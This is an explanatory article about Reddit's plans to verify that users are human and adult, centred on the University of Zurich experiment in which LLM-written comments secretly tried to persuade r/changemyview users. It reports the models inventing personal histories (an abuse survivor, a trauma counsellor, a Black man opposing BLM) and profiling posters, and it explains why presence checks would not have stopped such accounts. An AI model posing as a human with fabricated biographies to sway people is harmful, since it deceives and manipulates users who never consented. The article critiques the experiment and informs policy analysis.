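# Reddit's plan to verify that its users are human

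## The Zurich experiment and Reddit's announcement of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 Steve Huffman, the chief executive of the discussion site Reddit, announced that the company would need to know whether its users are human and, in some places, whether they are adults. Outside firms would do the checking, and Reddit would not learn users' identities. Nine days earlier, the volunteer moderators of one of the site's debate forums had disclosed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted AI-written comments there for four months. Huffman gave broader reasons for the plan, including new regulation, though journalists presented it as Reddit's response to the experiment.

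Reddit is a collection of forums, called subreddits, each with its own subject. Volunteer moderators write each forum's rules and remove posts that break them, while the company's staff enforce sitewide rules. Users post under a lasting username that need not be publicly linked to their legal name. Reddit usually calls this anonymity, though pseudonymity is more exact, since each username has a posting history and a reputation score that others can look up. The site had 121.4 million daily active users by the end of 2025, according to Business Chief's *How Reddit's CEO Uses a Human-Centric Focus to Drive Success*.

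The forum in the Zurich case, r/changemyview, dates from 2013 and had about 3.8 million subscribers in the spring of 2025. Users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Every direct reply must challenge at least one part of the opinion, and users award a "delta" (∆) to comments that change their view. Deltas are very useful to persuasion researchers because they publicly mark the arguments that changed people's views.

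The forum's moderators do not allow undisclosed bots or AI-written comments. Moderators elsewhere on Reddit had similar worries well before the experiment. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, interviewed fifteen of them and found that they generally thought AI-generated content was bad for their communities, though they saw legitimate reasons for using it.

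### How the experiment worked

The Zurich researchers, whom neither the university nor the moderators have named, described their work in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* Earlier experiments had found that large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that generate text, could match or beat people at persuasion, but many of those experiments used paid participants who knew they were being watched. The Zurich team wanted to study people who did not suspect it. From November 2024 to March 2025, its accounts commented on 1,061 posts in r/changemyview.

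Software did most of the work. A model first discarded any post that called for knowledge of events after 2023, because the writing models might not have it. The researchers then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, balancing the groups by topic and by how easy the post was to read:

- In the generic condition, the models received only the title and text of the post.
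- In the personalised condition, a separate model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The writing models then worked from those guesses as well as the post.
- In the community-aligned condition, the writer was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on old comments that had earned deltas.

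The generic and personalised replies came from a combination of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, all 2024 models that newer systems have since overtaken. For each post, the software produced 16 candidate replies, and another model picked one through a knockout tournament. The account posted the winning reply after a random delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment before it went up, to keep out harmful or unethical content.

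Many users later deleted their posts, and the researchers excluded those posts from the analysis. This left 478 observations, fewer than half of the posts they had commented on.

| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Rank among all users | Rank among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% | 98th percentile | 96th percentile |
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% | 99th percentile | 98th percentile |
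| Community-aligned | 9% | 5–14% | 88th percentile | 75th percentile |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% | – | – |

The human baseline is the average for direct replies to a post, and it counts a delta awarded at any point in the exchange that followed. That average is easy to beat because many people on the site comment in passing. The two columns of ranks are a better test. They show where the AI accounts would have ranked among everyone who had posted at least 30 comments in the forum over the previous year, based on each person's rate of earning deltas. The "experts" had also collected at least 30 deltas before that year began. Even generic replies, written without any knowledge of the poster, ranked above 96% of the experts.

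The experiment gives no good evidence that profiling people made the comments more persuasive, because the intervals for the generic and personalised conditions overlap almost completely. Profiling was one of the things that most angered the forum's members when they found out.

Press coverage gave larger totals, such as the 1,783 comments and 137 deltas in The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Those figures cover all of the accounts' activity, whereas the percentages in the table are based on the 478 posts that remained after exclusions. A rate combining deltas from one set with posts from the other would be meaningless. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later content analysis of the comments, used a released set of 1,532.

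### The invented lives

Many of the comments relied on biographies that the model had made up. 404 Media reported in *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* that one account described being the victim of statutory rape at 15. Another argued "as a Black man" against the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder also found a supposed surrogate mother who argued against a ban on paid surrogacy, along with invented doctors, lawyers and veterans.

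This was deliberate. The programmer Simon Willison drew attention to a planned prompt that forbade lying about facts and real events but let the models "make up a persona" and tell stories from that invented person's past. Two days after first writing about the case, Willison (2025) suggested in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that this may have skewed the comparison with humans, because debaters who can invent a life story may do better than those who stick to their own, whether they are people or machines.

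The objection is a good one, and the experiment cannot settle it, because none of the three conditions barred the models from inventing a past and no group of humans had permission to lie. (Some human commenters on the forum surely do lie, but nobody knows how many.) The figures therefore do not establish that LLMs reason or argue better than people. They are more relevant to the practical worry about what a covert operator could achieve on Reddit, since a real manipulator would also make up life stories.

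*We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, an academic commentary in Pursuit, also faulted the team for failing to control for bots, trolls, deleted posts and the workings of the delta system. That is partly unfair, since the researchers excluded deleted posts and checked that the bots' speed of reply did not explain the result. But they excluded many posts this way, and did not report whether the people who deleted them had been harder or easier to persuade.

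The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) pointed to a further assumption, that nobody else in the forum was using AI to improve their arguments. If some were, and if AI does help, the true human rate is below 3% and the gap is wider than it looks. Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told the magazine that the general finding fits the results of laboratory experiments, which makes the direction of the result easier to believe than its size.

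The researchers also reported that no user of the forum ever said they suspected the team's comments came from an AI. Reddit's own systems, however, hid 21 of the team's first 34 accounts.

### The dispute over consent

Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the university's ethics committee received a plan in April 2024, before the experiment, for four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. One of them involved chatbots in online forums. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers wrote in their abstract that the committee had approved the study, but the university says the committee could only make recommendations. The team did not follow at least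 the last one, as it knowingly broke the forum's ban on AI comments.

Search Engine Journal reproduced the moderators' further charge that the committee had reviewed a plan for arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without going back to it. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* revealed that the researchers had told the profiling model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", although no user had done so.

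After the experiment, the researchers wrote to the moderators and asked to debrief the forum. The moderators wanted an apology and a promise not to publish, and the researchers refused both. On 26 April 2025, after more than a month of talks, the moderators told the forum everything except the researchers' names. They also filed a complaint with the university. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the university replied that it had given the principal investigator a formal warning, but that suppressing publication wasn't justified because the risks were minimal and the insights important.

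The researchers argued that they could not have answered their question without deception. People who have agreed to take part in a persuasion experiment are on their guard, they said, so their reactions reveal little about how people behave when a bad actor approaches them unannounced. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's data, without deceiving anyone. Using archived data avoids deception, but researchers cannot use it to observe how the people in it would respond to a new argument.

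Research ethics allows studies of this kind within limits, which Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, set out in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The risk should be no greater than that of daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be worth the loss of consent. The researchers must then tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst added that research inside a community needs permission from whoever has authority over it, as a researcher would ask a school's administration before studying its pupils.

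The team plainly failed that last test, because nobody asked the moderators, who said they would have refused. Hurst also thought the account posing as a trauma therapist would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category, but admitted that a committee might not have foreseen it.

Other scholars were harsher. The Atlantic used the verdict of Amy Bruckman of the Georgia Institute of Technology as its headline. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, was more concerned about the forum itself, and asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, had left most other social media because of its hostility. He told the Washington Post that r/changemyview had been "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas" (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots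 in forum*). He still thought that the researchers meant well and were right about the challenge that AI poses.

Reddit sided with the moderators. On 28 April Ben Lee, its chief legal officer, announced formal legal demands against the university and the research team, whose conduct he described as "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts. Within days the researchers offered the forum a full apology, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. The university promised a stricter review process, including coordination with online communities before any such study. By then one of the researchers was writing to a colleague about dozens of death threats.

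### Huffman's post

Huffman made his announcement a week after Lee's, in a post titled "Reddit's next chapter". Social Media Today quoted a paragraph containing most of what he wrote on verification. Huffman wrote that Reddit would need to know whether each user was human and, "in some locations", whether the user was an adult. He wrote that "we never want to know" users' names or identities, and that various third-party services would give Reddit "the essential information and nothing else".

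In effect, Huffman described two checks, human verification and age verification, and said that Reddit itself would not want a third, identity verification. Human verification checks that a person is behind an account, without establishing which person. Age verification checks that the user is above a given age. Identity verification establishes who the user is, usually from a government document. Huffman did not address whether Reddit would try to stop one person from posing as many, although a single team in Zurich had just run 13 active accounts at once.

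Huffman's two reasons were to keep Reddit human and to meet "evolving regulatory requirements". He elaborated on the first in a passage included in PhoneArena's *Reddit is implementing ways to keep "unwelcome AI" out of the platform*, writing that unwelcome AI was the worry he heard most often from users and moderators, and that Reddit's value lay in real people sharing real opinions. The second reason mainly concerns whether users are adults, which was not an issue in the Zurich experiment.

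In the passages these outlets quoted, Huffman named neither the University of Zurich nor r/changemyview. The press linked his plan to the experiment, a connection that the timing makes plausible. Social Media Today described the plan as a response to the backlash over the experiment, and Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) followed its account of the study with the news that Reddit was stepping up verification. When Reddit's representatives spoke about the experiment directly, however, they described improvements to detection, which looks for suspicious behaviour without requiring anything from the user. Lee wrote of strengthening the company's detection of inauthentic content, and a spokesperson told Research Live that Reddit had refined its automated tools because of the incident.

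In the quoted paragraph, Huffman did not say what would trigger a check or whether every user would face one. He also did not name a vendor, give a date, or say what the outside firms would collect from users or how long they would keep it. Those last two omissions matter because he promised only that Reddit itself would not know a user's name.

Social Media Today guessed that Reddit would use Persona, a company that it said already handled ID checks for LinkedIn and YouTube, and would put some mark on verified users' profiles. Huffman had promised neither. He conceded that "no solution is perfect - including the status quo" and said he would share more as the work went on. He later limited the human checks to accounts that seem "fishy", according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*.

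## What each check proves, and how Reddit introduced them

Reddit began checking some users' ages ten weeks after Huffman's post, to comply with a British law. It did not publish a policy on human verification until March 2026. The tools Reddit has used or considered can establish four different things:

- Presence means that a human being did something when Reddit asked, such as touching a fingerprint sensor.
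- Distinct individuality means that the person behind an account is not also behind other accounts that passed the same check. Evidence of this goes by the name "proof of personhood".
- Adulthood usually means being at least 18.
- Identity normally means a legal name.

A check can prove one of these without proving the others. A fingerprint shows that someone is present, but the same finger can unlock a phone for ten accounts. A passport shows a name and a birthdate, but its owner could use it to verify any number of accounts unless someone records which passports have already been used.

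| Tool | What it can establish | What the user does | What Reddit receives | What an outside service receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey, including Face ID and Touch ID | Presence | Unlocks the passkey with a face, finger, PIN or touch | A cryptographic signature | No checking firm takes part |
| World ID (under consideration) | Distinct individuality | Visits an eye-scanning device once, then approves requests in an app | Proof that the user holds a valid World ID | Images of the face and irises at enrolment |
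| Persona, selfie | Adulthood, as an estimate | Takes a selfie | An estimated age | The selfie |
| Persona, government ID | Adulthood, and identity to Persona | Photographs the document | A date of birth | An image of the document |
| Apple or Google account | Adulthood | Uses the Reddit app with such an account | An age range, such as "18+" | Apple or Google already holds the account details |
| Age prediction | A guess at adulthood | Nothing | Reddit analyses data linked to the account | Some firms infer age from an email address |

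### Age checks in the UK and Australia

Britain's Online Safety Act requires websites to keep children away from pornography and some other harmful material. From 14 July 2025, UK users had to enter a birthdate and then confirm their age through Persona, the vendor the trade press had guessed in May, to see certain mature content on Reddit. They could either take a selfie, from which software estimates an age, or photograph a government document. Those who failed could try again, according to a Reddit help page that TechRound quoted. The digital-rights group EFF described UK users discovering on 25 July that some of their favourite communities were blocked by a screen offering these two options.

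Biometric Update's *Reddit deploys selfie and document age verification from Persona* quoted Reddit's explanation of what data each company would hold. Reddit would not have access to the photo and would store only the result of the check and the birthdate the user entered. Persona promised to keep the photo for no more than seven days and would not see which subreddits the user visited.

Persona gives a slightly different account in its own guidance for Reddit users. As it stood in November 2026, Persona's *FAQ* stated that an ID check sends Reddit the user's date of birth, while a selfie check sends the estimated age. Neither is anywhere near as revealing as a name. But a simple yes or no would be enough to open an adult forum, so a full date of birth sits awkwardly with Huffman's promise that Reddit would receive the essential information "and nothing else". (It does have one practical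 use, since Reddit can work out when a 17-year-old turns 18.)

The companies have also given three different accounts of how long Persona keeps the data. Reddit gave a limit of seven days in its UK statement and three days in later notices for Australia and the European Union. According to the FAQ, the data is deleted immediately after the check. Persona may have shortened the period over time, or it may vary by country.

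Under data-protection law, Reddit is the "controller" for these checks and Persona the "processor", which means Reddit decides what Persona collects and why. Using an outside firm keeps the photographs away from Reddit, but Reddit is still responsible for them. Persona sees the name on any passport or driving licence that a user submits. Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy*, which covers age checks in general, says some methods scan the user's facial geometry, with the user's express consent.

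The age check does little to show that each account belongs to a different person. Persona deletes its data, and Reddit keeps only an age or a birthdate, which thousands of other users may share. Nothing in the arrangement, as the two companies describe it, would prevent one adult from verifying several accounts.

Australia's law instead bars people under 16 from holding accounts on many social media services, whatever they want to look at. The regulator eSafety lists Reddit among the services covered from 10 December 2025. Companies that break the law risk fines of up to A$49.5 million, or about US$33 million, according to Newswav's *Reddit adds safety features for teens everywhere*. Reddit argued that it should not count as a social media app. When that failed, it complied, but Biometric Update's *Reddit users’ questions expose major shortcoming in age assurance effort* (2025) quoted its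 statement that it still disagreed with the government's reading of the law.

Social Media Today reported that new Australian users would give a birthdate when they signed up, and that a prediction model would estimate the age of everyone in the country with an account. People could still read Reddit without an account. The day before the rules took effect, many of the top comments under Reddit's notice came from users asking how the changes would work.

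An unchecked birthdate is weak evidence of age, and Reddit has already been penalised in Britain for relying on users' word. In February 2026 the UK's data-protection regulator fined the company £14.47 million because it had no way to enforce its own ban on children under 13 and had processed their data without a lawful basis. The fine covered a period before the Persona checks.

### Predicting age instead of checking it

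Reddit has since relied more on predicting users' ages. On 24 June 2026 it extended age checks to the European Union, the rest of the European Economic Area and Switzerland, citing the EU's Digital Services Act. According to PPC Land's *Reddit locks EU teen chat and ads* (2026), Reddit starts with data it already has: the user's email address, the account's age, the subreddits the user takes part in, and any birthdate or verification on file. Outside providers also infer ages from email addresses.

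If these signals clearly indicate an adult, Reddit generally asks for nothing more. Otherwise it may request an age range from the user's Apple account or, in some regions, Google account. Apple and Google return only a bracket such as "18+", so Reddit learns less than it does from Persona's document check. Users can still verify through Persona instead.

A user's age affects more than access to adult content. European users aged 13 to 15 have restricted chat, followers and profile visibility, and cannot change those settings. Those aged 16 and 17 start with the same restrictions but can lift them. Reddit also stopped showing personalised advertising to any European teenagers.

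On 7 December 2026 Reddit announced that it would predict users' ages worldwide. According to *Reddit Expands Restrictions for Kids and Teens* (Yildirim, 2026), Reddit's model starts with the account's age and data associated with its email address, and uses posts, comments and subscriptions only if those are not enough. Accounts that seem to belong to people aged 13 to 17 lose access to chat, public profiles, followers and mature content. Reddit already restricted accounts it knew belonged to teenagers (McNeal, 2026, *Reddit’s teen crackdown expands to users everywhere*), but a prediction can now trigger the restrictions anywhere.

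Adults whom the model mistakes for teenagers can verify their age through an outside provider or an app store. Reddit expects that the vast majority of users will never need to do this, because few of them are under 18. Reddit conceded that there would be mistakes, but neither Yildirim nor McNeal reports an error rate.

Predicting users' ages is better than checking everybody in that most adults don't have to send anyone a picture of their face or passport. But Reddit may analyse what people have written for clues to their age, and an adult whose writing or subscriptions resemble a teenager's has to provide evidence of their age.

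It also works best when readers have accounts. In October 2026 Huffman announced that Reddit would become a "primarily logged-in experience". McKay's *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon* (2026) quoted his argument that Reddit had grown too large to be useful without personalisation. Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026) cited curbing scraping and automated traffic as a key reason. Yildirim noted that the change would also help with age restrictions. Logging in does not prove that a user is human, since bots have accounts too.

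### World ID and the first talk of human checks

Reddit's plan for human verification emerged more slowly, and at first only through anonymous sources. *Reddit weighs using eyeball-scanning tech created by World crypto project* (The Block, 20 June 2025) relayed a report by the news site Semafor that Reddit was considering World ID, a proof-of-personhood service from Tools for Humanity, which OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman co-founded. The service began as Worldcoin, a project that gave cryptocurrency to people who agreed to have their eyes scanned.

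To get a World ID, a person visits an Orb, a sphere that photographs the face and irises. The system issues an ID only if it finds that the person has not enrolled before. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, explained that a signed copy of the Orb's image stays on the user's phone. When the user later verifies an account, the system is designed to send the website a cryptographic proof that the user holds a valid ID, without a name or an image. The proof can also include a code specific to that website, which would let Reddit detect one person trying to verify twice.

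The eye scan shows that a unique person enrolled, but cannot by itself show who is holding the phone a year later. World's service for the video-meeting company Zoom addresses this by comparing the Orb's image with a new selfie and with frames from the call. If all three match, a "Human" badge appears for 24 hours by default, which employers can extend to 30 days. A text forum has no video to compare, so Reddit would have to decide whether to ask for new selfies and how often.

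When Reddit chose Persona the following month, Biometric Update called it a pivot, because the earlier talks had reportedly been about possibly using World for age checks. But age checks and proof of personhood serve different purposes, and the same article acknowledged that World might still have a role. In its UK announcement, Reddit wrote that it would like to be able to confirm whether users were human, adding "more to come about that later".

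In December 2025, Reddit began a limited test of verified profiles for brands, publishers and creators, with a grey checkmark beside their names. The checkmark publicly identifies accounts that opt in, but does not show whether an ordinary pseudonymous user is a person.

Huffman discussed human verification again in an interview with the technology podcast TBPN. Lakhani's *Reddit Wants to Verify You Are Human. Its Users May Not Cooperate* (2026) dated the interview to 20 March 2026. Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* (2026) reported that Huffman ranked the options by how much they demand of users. Face ID and Touch ID, Apple's systems for unlocking a device with a face or fingerprint, were the "most lightweight", because somebody has to look at or touch something. Decentralised outside services and those that need no ID came next, and ID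 checks were the most burdensome. Huffman expected it to take a while to find the right middle ground.

### The policy of March 2026

Five days later, on 25 March, Huffman published a policy titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". PPC Land (2026) divided it into four parts: labeling permitted bots, removing harmful ones, verifying suspicious accounts, and making reporting easier for users.

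Reddit looks for signs of automation, such as how fast an account posts, and may ask the holder of a suspicious account to confirm that a person is there. Suspicious accounts could include those run by web agents, which are programs that use a website as a visitor would, without registering as an app. Reddit may restrict an account that fails. Huffman wrote that these requests would be rare and would not affect most users, and he ruled out sitewide human verification and sitewide ID checks.

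Reddit also uses reports from users to detect bots, including informal comments that accuse another account of being one. These reports could help Reddit find bots that its software misses. They also give people a way to harass someone whose opinions they dislike, and PPC Land noted that Huffman described no specific safeguard against that in his post.

Huffman's privacy promise was broader than the one made in May 2025 because it also covered what outside firms would learn. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) quotes him as saying that no system would expose a user's real-world identity to Reddit, or a user's Reddit name and activity to an outside service.

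Engadget reported that the checks would rely on passkeys and Face ID for now, and that Reddit was considering alternatives, including World ID. PPC Land and Help Net Security described all the methods, including passkeys, as options Reddit was still exploring, so it is unclear how much of the system was running when Huffman announced it.

A passkey is a login credential that a phone, computer or password manager stores. Press accounts did not go into the mechanics of Reddit's version, but passkeys follow a common standard:

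1. The user's device creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys. It gives the website the public key and keeps the private one.
2. When the website wants to check the user, it sends the device a random challenge.
3. The user approves with a face scan, fingerprint, PIN or touch.
4. The device signs the challenge with the private key, and the website uses the public key to confirm that the signature is genuine.

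The website never receives the face scan or fingerprint. Apple's Face ID is one way to approve the request, and a user who dislikes face scans can normally enter a PIN instead.

Reddit acknowledged that a passkey shows only that "a human probably did something" and does not prove individuality, according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. PPC Land suggested that this is because one passkey could be used for several accounts. A passkey normally belongs to a single account, but the result is much the same because one person can create a new passkey for each account, and Reddit cannot tell from the passkeys alone that they belong to the same person.

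World ID would fill that gap. Huffman wrote that the internet needs services like it, in which account information, usage data and identity "never mix". He was endorsing the design without committing to buy the product.

He put government ID last, calling it "the least secure, least private, and least preferred" method, and said that governments such as those of the UK and Australia require it. That comment conflates checking a user's age with checking that the user is human. The British and Australian age rules do not require Reddit to establish that an adult account is human, and UK users could choose a selfie instead of a document.

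The human checks also don't test whether a person wrote an account's posts, so an account holder who passes a passkey check and then pastes in a chatbot's reply has met Reddit's own requirement. Huffman accepted that people would use AI to write, even if others found it annoying, and set no sitewide rule against it. Individual communities can still ban it, as r/changemyview does.

### Labels for permitted bots

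Many automated accounts on Reddit are useful, including tools that help moderators with repetitive work. Under the March policy, these accounts carry an [App] label so that users can assume an account without one belongs to a person. Harmful bots get no label because Reddit's policy is to remove them.

Help Net Security described two labels. Programs built with Reddit's own tools, on its Developer Platform, are labelled "Developer Platform App", and other permitted automated accounts are labelled "App". Reddit had previously labelled content from apps on its platform, and from 31 March 2026 it moved the labels to account profiles.

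Developers can register their bots, and Reddit also notifies accounts it has identified as automated. It offered a possible payment to developers who registered before the end of June and moved their bots to its platform.

Accounts that mix automated and personal use are harder to classify. A moderator might run a script for routine tasks but type every comment by hand, and PPC Land reported that such an account could still receive the label. Huffman acknowledged the problem and indicated that Reddit would try to distinguish full automation from accounts that a person meaningfully controls. Reddit advises keeping separate accounts for automated and personal use, which is sensible but relies on developers to cooperate.

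### What has happened since

Press coverage up to early December 2026 does not report that Reddit has adopted World ID. Dina (2026), in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*, reported that the service was expanding at Zoom, Tinder and the document-signing company Docusign, and Torpey reported in October on its wider release to Zoom's business customers.

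The coverage also doesn't report how many accounts Reddit has asked to prove a human was present, or how many failed. The closest figure is Huffman's statement that Reddit removes an average of 100,000 accounts a day. PPC Land later clarified that this reflects a long-standing operation, so it doesn't measure the effect of the new policy. A useful count would separate bots that failed from people who refused or couldn't complete the check, since Reddit may restrict an account in any of those cases.

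## Whether the checks would stop accounts like those in the experiment

A presence check probably would not have stopped the Zurich accounts. Sceptics put it more strongly, and Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) argued that the accounts "would have passed". The argument has three premises:

1. People were behind the Zurich accounts.
2. Reddit's check establishes only that a person is behind an account.
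3. Reddit's sitewide rules allow people to post AI-written text.

The evidence for the first premise comes from the researchers. *Can AI Change Your View?* describes the accounts as "semi-automated" and reports that a researcher reviewed every comment. The researchers told the forum the same thing, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*. Outsiders cannot tell how careful the review was, but the argument depends only on a person having been there to do it.

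Reddit CEO Steve Huffman wrote in March 2026 that the company was focused on making sure there was "a real, live human" behind each account, Engadget reported.

The third is also policy, since Huffman declined in the same post to restrict AI-assisted writing across the site. Even so, Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, had said in April 2025 that the experiment violated the sitewide rules, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. Reddit could therefore still have banned an account that passed the check, once it knew what the account was for.

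Reddit had no such check during the experiment, so the conclusion that the accounts could have passed is an inference, though a strong one. Under the current policy, Reddit asks only accounts that look automated to verify, so the accounts its filters missed might never have been asked. If they had been, a researcher could have approved the request with a fingerprint, and this would not have been a lie, because a person was there.

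### One team with 13 accounts

Reports differ on how many accounts the team had. The researchers told the forum they had used 13, according to heise online, while *How Far Did They Go?* gives a total of 34. The most likely explanation is that the team created 34 and had 13 left after Reddit hid the 21 that 404 Media reported.

The number of deltas fits this explanation. *How Far Did They Go?* cites public tallies of between 6 and 12 deltas per account. At that rate, 13 accounts would have earned between 78 and 156, which is consistent with the known total of 137. All 34 accounts would have earned at least 204.

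Under a presence check, one researcher could have verified all 13 accounts in a few minutes, with a separate passkey for each.

A distinct-individual check such as World ID could show Reddit that a handful of people were behind the 13 accounts. That would reduce the number of accounts only if Reddit also limited how many each person may have, and Reddit lets people hold several. Tools for Humanity designed the technology with a per-person limit in mind because, according to Semafor's *Reddit considers iris scanning Orb developed by a Sam Altman startup*, it needed to stop people from collecting more than their share of its cryptocurrency.

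A limit of one account per person would hardly reduce the output of a team of four that wanted to repeat the experiment. The 13 Zurich accounts posted 1,783 comments in almost four months, or about 15 a day in total and slightly more than one per account. To match that, each member of the team would have to post slightly fewer than four comments a day, which is not unusual for a keen user.

Having fewer accounts would have made the invented biographies harder to sustain. *How Far Did They Go?* reports that 43% of the released comments made a first-person claim to some identity, such as being a lawyer, an immigrant or a veteran. Each account would have had to claim more of these identities, and a suspicious reader might have noticed contradictions in its posting history. But Reddit has since let users hide their posting histories. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) reports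 that moderators complained that bot farms were exploiting this, and that one proposed requiring accounts to be at least a year old before they could hide their histories. Reddit's automated detection works whether or not a history is visible, so the change mainly affects moderators and other users.

A strict limit would also hurt people who have good reasons for a second account. Neowin's *Reddit is considering using FaceID and passkeys to prove you're a human* (2026) noted that people use the site to confess secrets, ask for advice on sensitive subjects and blow the whistle. Someone who discusses gardening under one username and an abusive marriage under another would have to discuss both under the same username or stop discussing one of them. Huffman himself argued in a June 2026 post, covered by PPC Land (2026), that pseudonymity "can create safety, honesty, and participation".

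A looser limit of three accounts per person would spare most of these users, but a team of four could then run 12 accounts, almost as many as the Zurich team had. A limit within each forum looks more promising. People could keep as many accounts as they liked across the site but use only one in r/changemyview. Press coverage of Reddit's policy mentions no limit of either kind.

An identity check would have made the researchers easier to hold to account. They presumably had valid passports and could have passed, but a company would then have known their names. That might well have deterred university employees, who have careers to lose, but it would be less of a deterrent to an operator working for a foreign government. Even this check would not have exposed the false biographies, because a passport doesn't show whether its holder is a trauma counsellor or a survivor of abuse.

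### What Reddit's filters caught and readers missed

The researchers reported that users of the forum "never raised concerns" that AI had written the comments, but Lee said that Reddit had been "able to detect many of these fake accounts". Novaknown sided with the researchers, claiming in the heading of its article that nobody caught the comments. That is wrong if Reddit's filters hid 21 of the 34 accounts.

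The researchers' statement and Lee's can both be true, because readers and filters had different information. Readers had the text of a comment and whatever they could see of the account's history. Reddit's software can also examine how an account behaves, although Lee did not say which signals identified these accounts. The filters may have detected ordinary signs of spam, in which case their success is weak evidence that Reddit can recognise AI-written text. Readers also had little chance to become suspicious of an account once Reddit had hidden it.

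Both sides also had an interest in how the episode looked. The researchers wanted to show that AI comments could pass unnoticed, and they could see public accusations but not readers' unspoken doubts. Lee was defending a company whose users had just learned of a four-month deception. In the statement Engadget quoted, he said "many" without giving a number or dates, and that doesn't include the 13 accounts that stayed active and persuaded readers.

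Some of the users who failed to notice the experiment's accounts may themselves have been AI. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* pointed out that Reddit hosts so much AI-generated content that the researchers may have tested how well LLMs persuade other LLMs. Nobody had verified that the original posters were human either.

The readers' failure is consistent with other research. *How Far Did They Go?*, by Kokil Jaidka and Saifuddin Ahmed, cites several studies from 2022 and 2023 in which people struggled to tell AI-generated text from human writing, and models have improved a great deal since then.

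Jaidka and Ahmed found differences between the Zurich comments and human-written arguments from the same forum. The AI comments appealed to authority more often, were more adversarial, and relied more on outside sources than on personal experience. About 93% of them contained some disagreement or correction, and 75% cited an external source such as a law or a research report. These differences between large sets of comments might help software that can examine everything an account has posted, but they are not much use to someone reading a single reply, since plenty of people also disagree and cite sources.

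Jaidka and Ahmed describe newer experiments that support the researchers' warning that covert AI persuasion could work. In large preregistered experiments by Bai and colleagues (2025), messages from LLMs shifted people's attitudes on policy. In a randomised trial by Salvi and colleagues (2024), people who debated a personalised LLM changed their views more than people who debated a human. The LLM's advantage shrank without personalisation, whereas in the Zurich experiment the generic comments did about as well as the personalised ones. Jaidka and Ahmed add that even modest average effects matter when messages are cheap to produce in large numbers.

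### Reddit's case for the checks

A presence check is most useful against large numbers of automated accounts. The Zurich team had a person read every comment, but a spammer has little reason to pay for that. Huffman argued that a passkey check "gets you pretty far", according to Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics passkeys for proof of personhood*. PPC Land argued that every verification step raises the cost of running automated accounts at scale.

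If each check took a person 30 seconds (an assumed figure), verifying 13 accounts would take less than seven minutes, while verifying 10,000 would take about 83 hours. The total time rises with the number of accounts, however long each check takes. A small, patient team would barely notice the extra work. The burden on a large operation would depend on how often Reddit sends requests, which Huffman has said will be rare.

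Reddit also presents the checks as an addition to its other defences. It still looks for suspicious behaviour, and it can use a check when an account looks automated but might belong to a person. Without one, Reddit would have to choose between banning a possible human and leaving a possible bot alone. This is a benefit whether or not the check would have caught the Zurich team.

The experiment showed the weakness of leaving AI-written text to each community's rules. Retraction Watch reported that the researchers knew about r/changemyview's ban but thought the study was worth doing anyway. A ban lets moderators remove AI comments but does not help them find any. It also adds to the work of these volunteers, who made more than 52% of all post and comment removals in the second half of 2025, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026).

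Huffman also argues that Reddit's voting and volunteer moderation have always had to deal with bad content. "Before there was AI slop, there was slop," he wrote. Votes may well bury lazy AI writing, but readers liked the AI comments in the experiment enough to give the team's accounts more than 10,000 points of comment karma, Reddit's measure of reputation.

### How much the other defences catch

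Huffman wrote in a June 2026 post that Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day, often before anyone sees what they post. He said it also blocks up to 23 million views of spam and revokes nearly 2 million inauthentic votes daily.

On 6 July 2026 Reddit described how it was using LLMs against spam. Its systems examine signals from the moment someone creates an account, and it uses LLMs to detect coordinated fake behaviour too subtle for its older software. Reddit reported that its automated systems had caught about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter of the year. According to The Star, Reddit attributed the increase in detected spam to better tools and said spam overall had not risen meaningfully.

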